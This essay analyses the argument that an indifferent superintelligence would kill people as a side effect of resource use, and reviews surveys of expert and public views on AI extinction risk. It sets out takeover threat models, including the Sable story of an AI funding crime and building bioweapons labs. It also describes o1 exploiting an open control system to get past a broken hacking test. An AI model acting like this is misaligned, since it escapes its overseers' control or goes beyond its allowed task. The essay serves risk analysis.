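Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if AI systems that no longer needed people had no reason to harm them, people would die unless the systems had a reason to spare them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, in a list of claims that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. The system doesn't hate anyone, but it could make paperclips out of the atoms in human bodies, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan agrees that AI systems would not be "automatically nice".

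The atoms in human bodies would be of little use to an AI system, since all human bodies together weigh less than a billion tons, about a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Farmland, sunlight and a mild climate would be much more useful to a system with large plans, and people could not live without them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The slitshells of the Coosa River died out as a side effect of how people used the river. This argument doesn't depend on rivalry between AI systems and humans, so pointing out that AI systems did not evolve doesn't answer it.

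Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. In The Spectator's retelling, solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, and tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil. Before that, Sable funds organised crime and builds a laboratory for biological weapons, so the story includes deliberate attack as well as indifference.

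### What the argument assumes

The argument from indifference needs four assumptions:

1. The AI has aims so large that more resources always help.
2. It is self-sufficient, or can become so before the damage stops it.
3. People cannot effectively resist.
4. It cares too little about people to leave them what they need.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) defends the first assumption with an incident from a hacking test. OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the hidden answer. Yudkowsky says reinforcement learning on hard problems had taught o1 to notice errors and try other routes. He doubts that any equally simple model could solve such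 problems and yet give up when the test was broken.

The incident is good evidence of persistence, as is the much larger attack on Hugging Face two years later. But o1 had no further use for the network once it had the answer. An agent can pursue a small goal persistently, so persistence doesn't show that a system's goals are large.

Yudkowsky's commercial argument is better. If an AI system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that cure cancer and make large profits, and one ambitious system is enough to use up the sunlight, however many modest ones there are. Customers, rather than natural selection, would favor ambitious systems. But customers also want to stay alive, so a company would have to misjudge a system or lose control of it before its ambitions could threaten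 human lives.

He adds that a modest goal can lead to an extreme plan. An AI system that only wants to be 99 percent sure that an office won't run out of coffee could build a second machine that maximises the world's coffee supply. This is a fair warning against relying on modest goals, but the system could also meet its goal by buying a few extra bags of coffee, which would take much less effort.

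The argument assumes an AI that can survive without people, which puts the danger further off. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants.

### What humans and AI systems need

Humans and AI systems already compete for some things, but they would compete for others only if AI became vastly larger:

| | What humans need | What AI systems need | When they compete |
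|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, at about 100 watts per person | Electricity | Now, on some power grids; over farmland, only if power plants or solar panels covered much of the land |
| Water | Fresh water to drink and to grow food | Water for many cooling systems | Now, in some dry regions |
| Minerals | Metals for homes, tools and machines | Copper, silicon and dozens of other elements | Now, through prices |
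| Air | Oxygen | No oxygen, which corrodes some parts | Only if industry changed the whole atmosphere |
| Temperature | A narrow range; humid air at 35 °C can kill within hours | Chips often run at 70 to 90 °C | Only if AI heated the planet |

In 2025 data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). This was roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and much of it went to websites, video and company records rather than AI. The share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity. Competition for electricity on this scale can raise people's bills or delay new housing, but it does not threaten anyone's survival.

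Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 GW, more than 14 times the average power of all data centers. If crops turned 1 percent of the sunlight they received into food, feeding everyone would take 80,000 GW of sunlight, or about 0.05 percent of what reaches the Earth. Real farming is much less efficient, and farms cover more than a third of the land. An AI economy could therefore make people go hungry by outbidding farmers for land, long before it used all the sunlight.

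### How much computing would heat the planet

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so heating all of it by one watt per square metre would take

5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² × 1 W/m² = 5.1 × 10¹⁴ W = 510,000 GW

This is some 9,200 times what data centers used in 2025, or about 13 doublings. If their use grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years until then is

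t = ln(9,200) / ln(1 + g)

We can estimate the warming from the climate's response to carbon dioxide. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, or about 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre. Ten watts per square metre would therefore warm it by roughly 8 °C, although the climate might not respond in proportion to such a large change.

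| Growth per year | Years to 1 W/m² (about 0.8 °C) | Years to 10 W/m² (about 8 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 187 | 234 |
| 10% | 96 | 120 |
| 20% | 50 | 63 |
| 50% | 23 | 28 |
| 100% | 13 | 16 |

Data centers' electricity use has recently grown by 10 to 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, their waste heat would stay negligible for decades, but it would reach one watt per square metre of Earth's surface after 50 years and ten times that 13 years later. According to Globaia's *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, human civilisation developed while the average global temperature stayed within about one degree of its pre-industrial level. A rise of 8 °C would make some hot, humid regions deadly for part of the year, while chips that run at 80 °C would need only better cooling.

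The table shows how much the danger depends on speed, though it isn't a forecast, since no industry grows at a constant rate for a century. Fifty years is a long time to notice the problem and pass laws. Sable's generators, by contrast, copy themselves every hour. If each one produced a kilowatt, a single generator and its descendants would reach one watt per square metre in about 39 hours, provided they never ran out of materials.

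Solar panels add much less heat than fusion or fission, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But if panels deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, generating 510,000 GW would require about 13 million square kilometres of land, roughly four-fifths of the area of the world's cropland. A solar-powered AI economy would therefore threaten the food supply before its waste heat mattered much. One that burned gas or coal would warm the planet sooner than the table shows, because over time the carbon dioxide traps far more heat than burning the fuel releases.

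Slow growth would give people time to resist. John Clark Levin thinks they would resist, so he considers explosive industrial growth unlikely to kill people who passively let it happen, unless AI makes everyone powerless almost instantly. He expects an AI takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, war is a more likely cause of death than waste heat, and indifference explains less of the danger than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. However, humans have been slow to stop the warming they cause, even though no AI has stopped them from acting.

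### Whether sparing humans would be cheap enough

Suppose that an AI system has become self-sufficient and that people can no longer stop it. It would still spare them if

v + t + r > c

where v is the value it places on people for their own sake, t is what it gains from trading with them, r is what it would cost to remove them, and c is what it gives up by leaving them what they need. The argument from indifference assumes that v is zero. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the book's online supplement, makes two central claims about the left side: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, which makes t small, and AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

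Optimists usually start with c. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light (about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave a small gap for the Earth. Without the gap, waste heat from the collectors might still keep the Earth warm, but it would arrive as infrared, which plants can't grow on.

Yudkowsky accepts the number but denies that it helps. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his wealth, but Arnault won't hand it over just because he is rich. Even if he kept spending $77 at a time on random things until his money ran out, he would probably never buy any particular one, because there are far more possible purchases than he could afford. In the formula, c is small but still greater than zero.

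This is correct if v, t and r are all zero. But the smaller c is, the less it takes to outweigh it, so if c is small enough, people would be safe from an AI that cared about them very slightly, though not from a completely indifferent one.

A related reply is that space contains so many resources that an AI system would not need the Earth's. *On Eating the Sun* explains why this may not keep the Earth safe. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so a system that went into space for materials and energy could well begin with the Sun. A system could also use the resources of both space and the Earth, and it would have to build its first rockets and factories from the Earth's.

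### Whether people could pay their way

People could also offer something in exchange, which would raise t. Economists have a well-known result, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example with two invented countries, each of which wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
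|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes extra buns and exchanges 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries save time, although Freedonia is faster at everything.

The calculation compares trade with no trade. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and make more on it than Sylvania would. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlers in America, who often found taking the land more profitable than trading with the people who lived there.

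Comparative advantage might fail to protect people even if AI systems steal nothing from them. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but the wage can still be too low to live on. If an AI system could do a day's human work with 50 cents' worth of electricity, no employer would pay a person more than 50 cents for that work, and 50 cents would not buy a day's food. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the economist Noah Smith expects people to keep their jobs unless they have to compete with AI for a scarce resource such as energy.

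A government could prevent this by reserving land and energy for people, or by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Trade would then protect people as long as they controlled the government and the law, but the argument from indifference is about a time when they no longer do.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

The remaining hope is that v is small but not zero. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people would die if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep them alive. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that by keeping people alive, the systems would give up well under a billionth of everything they might eventually obtain in space.

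Humans routinely spend more than a billionth of the world's yearly economic output on animals. That fraction is only about $110,000, and conservation groups spend many millions of dollars a year on gorillas alone. Yet gorillas are endangered, because the people who clear their forests are mostly not the people who donate to save them. The concern of some people doesn't restrain the others, and slight concern in one AI system might similarly fail to protect humans from a second system without it.

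Redwood Research lists industrial competition between AI systems among three situations in which slight concern for humans would not be enough to protect them. A system that spared the Earth could fall behind its rivals. If two systems started at the same size, and one doubled its industry every year while the other grew by only 90 percent because it left room for people, the first would be about two-thirds larger after ten years. It might then take over the second system's share. Such a race would favour systems that cared less about humans, so evolutionary competition could matter even if natural selection had played no part in making them.

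Another danger is impatience. A system that values the distant future as much as the present loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But a system that values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait would lose about 0.08 percent of the total, more than 800,000 times a billionth. To lose only a billionth, it would need a discount rate of about a millionth of a percent a year. Redwood Research replies that a very impatient system would also have less reason to take over in the first place, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

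A system might also simply fail to act on such a tiny preference, as people and organisations often do with their own lowest priorities.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would take a form that helps them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber us. Or it might preserve humans but edit them to suit its taste, much as conservationists who love nature might remove the parasites. They don't predict any of these outcomes. They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the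 time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, and that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.

These examples are better evidence that people would lose control than that they would die out. In several of them, humans survive in a world that someone else has arranged. Redwood Research also thinks that keeping people alive would take fewer resources than giving them a good life. A system with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and store them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. An AI that did either would have displaced humans without making them extinct.

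Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill around half of all people on average. He attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, the danger described by the argument from indifference. Another 5 come from violence during the takeover, and 4 from AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He calls his notes speculative and low-effort, and these figures are not estimates of how likely a takeover is.

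Most of the 15 percent depends on how often an AI system that had escaped human control would still care slightly about people. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would have some motive to keep them alive at about 85 percent, including cases where other powerful agents, such as aliens, would compensate the AI for sparing humanity. A reader commenting under his notes puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, with only about 1 percent for concern that comes from training. The reader argues that if developers had managed to give an AI real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Tests of current models can't settle this, because they couldn't detect a preference so weak that a system would devote only a billionth of its resources to it, or show whether that preference would survive years of competition and redesign.

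## What surveys show about how people judge these premises

Greenblatt and the reader who disagreed with him gave very different estimates for the same step of the argument. Surveys can show how common such disagreements are and which steps cause them. But in most surveys, people estimate how likely the conclusion is, and only a few questions address anything close to one of the four premises.

### Arguments shown to the American public

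In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. One argument was a control, in which the only reason given for thinking that AI might threaten humanity was that it might contribute substantially to music production.

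The second-species argument was moderately effective at raising people's estimates. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. The second-species argument came in the next group, with two others about powerful new agents. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. One reader of the results suggested this was because the argument put the experts' estimate at around 5 percent, which was lower than many people's first answers. The median first answer was 11 percent.

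How compelling people found the arguments is harder to interpret. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3, and the control ranked third, although it was third from last at raising estimates. Another reader pointed out that the control may be a good argument for its own conclusion, that AI will contribute to music.

The change in estimates is a better measure, but it was small. In the largest round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read the second-species argument. At the overall rates, nine of those would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it. A few people changing their minds could therefore have moved the argument several places in the ranking.

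Counterarguments seem to have had a larger effect. When Grace and Young listed some under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When they left the counterarguments out, estimates rose overall. However, these were different rounds of the poll, which may have differed in other ways. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1 percent", than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

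Grace and Young call the poll small and "scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking. They found many answers hard to make sense of. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking about single premises. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and about 10 percent responded. Of the 111 experts in the sample, about two-thirds were academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four:

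| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
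| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field finds two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree with the last three statements, while those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to agree with the first. Field interprets the second group as thinking of future AI as more like a species than a tool, though none of the nine statements mentions species.

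The clusters are also loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many experts probably hold some beliefs from each cluster.

Safety researchers almost unanimously reject the idea that people can always turn AI off, while academics and people in industry are close to neutral on average. The three groups differ much less on whether drives will emerge, with averages less than 0.4 points apart. But the sample included very few safety researchers, probably only seven, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for example). Most of them also came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

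The first statement is hard to use as a test of the motive premise because it is unclear whether "drives" includes instrumental goals. An expert who accepts Bostrom's argument but thinks only evolution produces real drives could reasonably agree or disagree with it.

### Whether disagreement follows familiarity

Most of Field's experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence," the technical term for the idea of instrumental goals. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and among academics the figure was 70 percent. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Yet 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, which means many of the experts must have reached a similar conclusion without being familiar with the term.

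People who knew the term were somewhat more worried. Of these, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about twenty people knew the term, so the gap amounts to two or three people. Field found a clearer difference with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

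Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Causation could also run the other way, because people who think a danger is real are more likely to read about it. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but their knowledge isn't evidence for astrology. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute those experts' concern to ignorance of how AI systems work.

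A small experiment within the survey tested more directly whether reading about AI risk changes experts' views. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had an effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that experts are sceptical only because nobody has explained the argument to them. The evidence is limited, though, because reading a passage for less than five minutes is very different from spending years in the field.

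AI experts also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the largest AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know about results that academics haven't seen, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies.

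### AI researchers' estimates of extinction

AI Impacts has run four much larger surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The main question about extinction was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. In 2023 the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

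The median doubled in about a year, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small share of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If two percentage points fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10. Researchers also disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

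These figures measure belief in a much broader claim than the displacement argument. A researcher who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus could give a high probability and still think that AI systems will never want anything. Portfolio reports that around 70 percent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, while 46 percent had the same level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The most common concern, at 83 percent, was false information such as deepfakes.

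The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey asked about power-seeking more directly, as one of several traits that future AI systems might have. "Take actions to attain power" was among the traits researchers least expected, according to *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides from Rose-Hulman. This suggests that many researchers doubt the motive premise, at least for typical systems. But the premise could still be true of a few very powerful ones. Field's statement about drives, which got 51 percent agreement, concerned "sufficiently advanced" systems, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

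AI Impacts also asked about motives indirectly in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a question on whether Russell's argument about highly advanced AI raised an important problem. The argument covers both badly chosen objectives and self-protection, so a researcher could consider the problem important because of either.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked researchers to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubts that most respondents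 analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains that AI Impacts asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Grace replies that it is important to know whether researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four differently worded questions about such outcomes got similar answers. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on one unlucky phrase, but all four questions bring up extinction, so they may share the same framing. Dietterich's point about assuming human-level machines doesn't apply to the main question, which mentions only "future AI advances".

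Portfolio cites another survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3 percent named existential risk. This is compatible with the high estimates researchers give when asked directly about extinction, because someone can put the chance at 10 percent and still worry more about something else.

Framing can affect answers even when two questions seem nearly the same. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead, the answer was 2098.

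The results also depend on who responds. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest round responded, and people who reject the questions may decline, as Dietterich did. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Such effects can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a slightly altered version of the main question before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

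### Premises without a question of their own

None of these surveys measured views on the capability premise or the conflict premise separately. AI Impacts asks when machines will surpass people, but not whether that would give machines power over people. Its question about extinction covers the harm conflict might cause, but not whether AI systems would use or change something people need. Field's statement about the off switch covers part of the persistence premise, whether AI systems could keep running without human consent. No survey covered the other part, whether they could do so without human labour, and the published forecasts by Cotra and Lee are the opinions of two people.

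An invented example shows why a single overall probability can't fill this gap. Suppose that two researchers each estimate the chance that every premise is true, assuming that the earlier ones are:

| | Capability | Motive | Persistence | Conflict | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 90% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Second researcher | 90% | 80% | 20% | 70% | 10% |

Two researchers who doubt different premises could give the same answer to a question about the conclusion. But if new experiments convinced both that the motive premise was certainly true, the first researcher's estimate for the conclusion would rise to about 50 percent and the second's to only 13 percent. To predict how evidence will change people's minds, we need to know which premise they doubt.

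Even separate questions would only show what people believe. Agreement is better evidence when people know the subject and have formed their opinions independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives an extreme example of answers that aren't independent. It reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question and notes that their answers probably echo published polls of experts, so their agreement adds little evidence. Researchers who read the same articles and talk to one another are more independent than the models, but not completely.

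*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, acknowledges that the respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting. They are well placed to judge whether training could produce a system that seeks resources, but the other premises depend largely on other fields. A power-grid engineer probably knows more than a machine-learning researcher about how long the grid would run without people, and an agronomist knows more about how much land people need for food.
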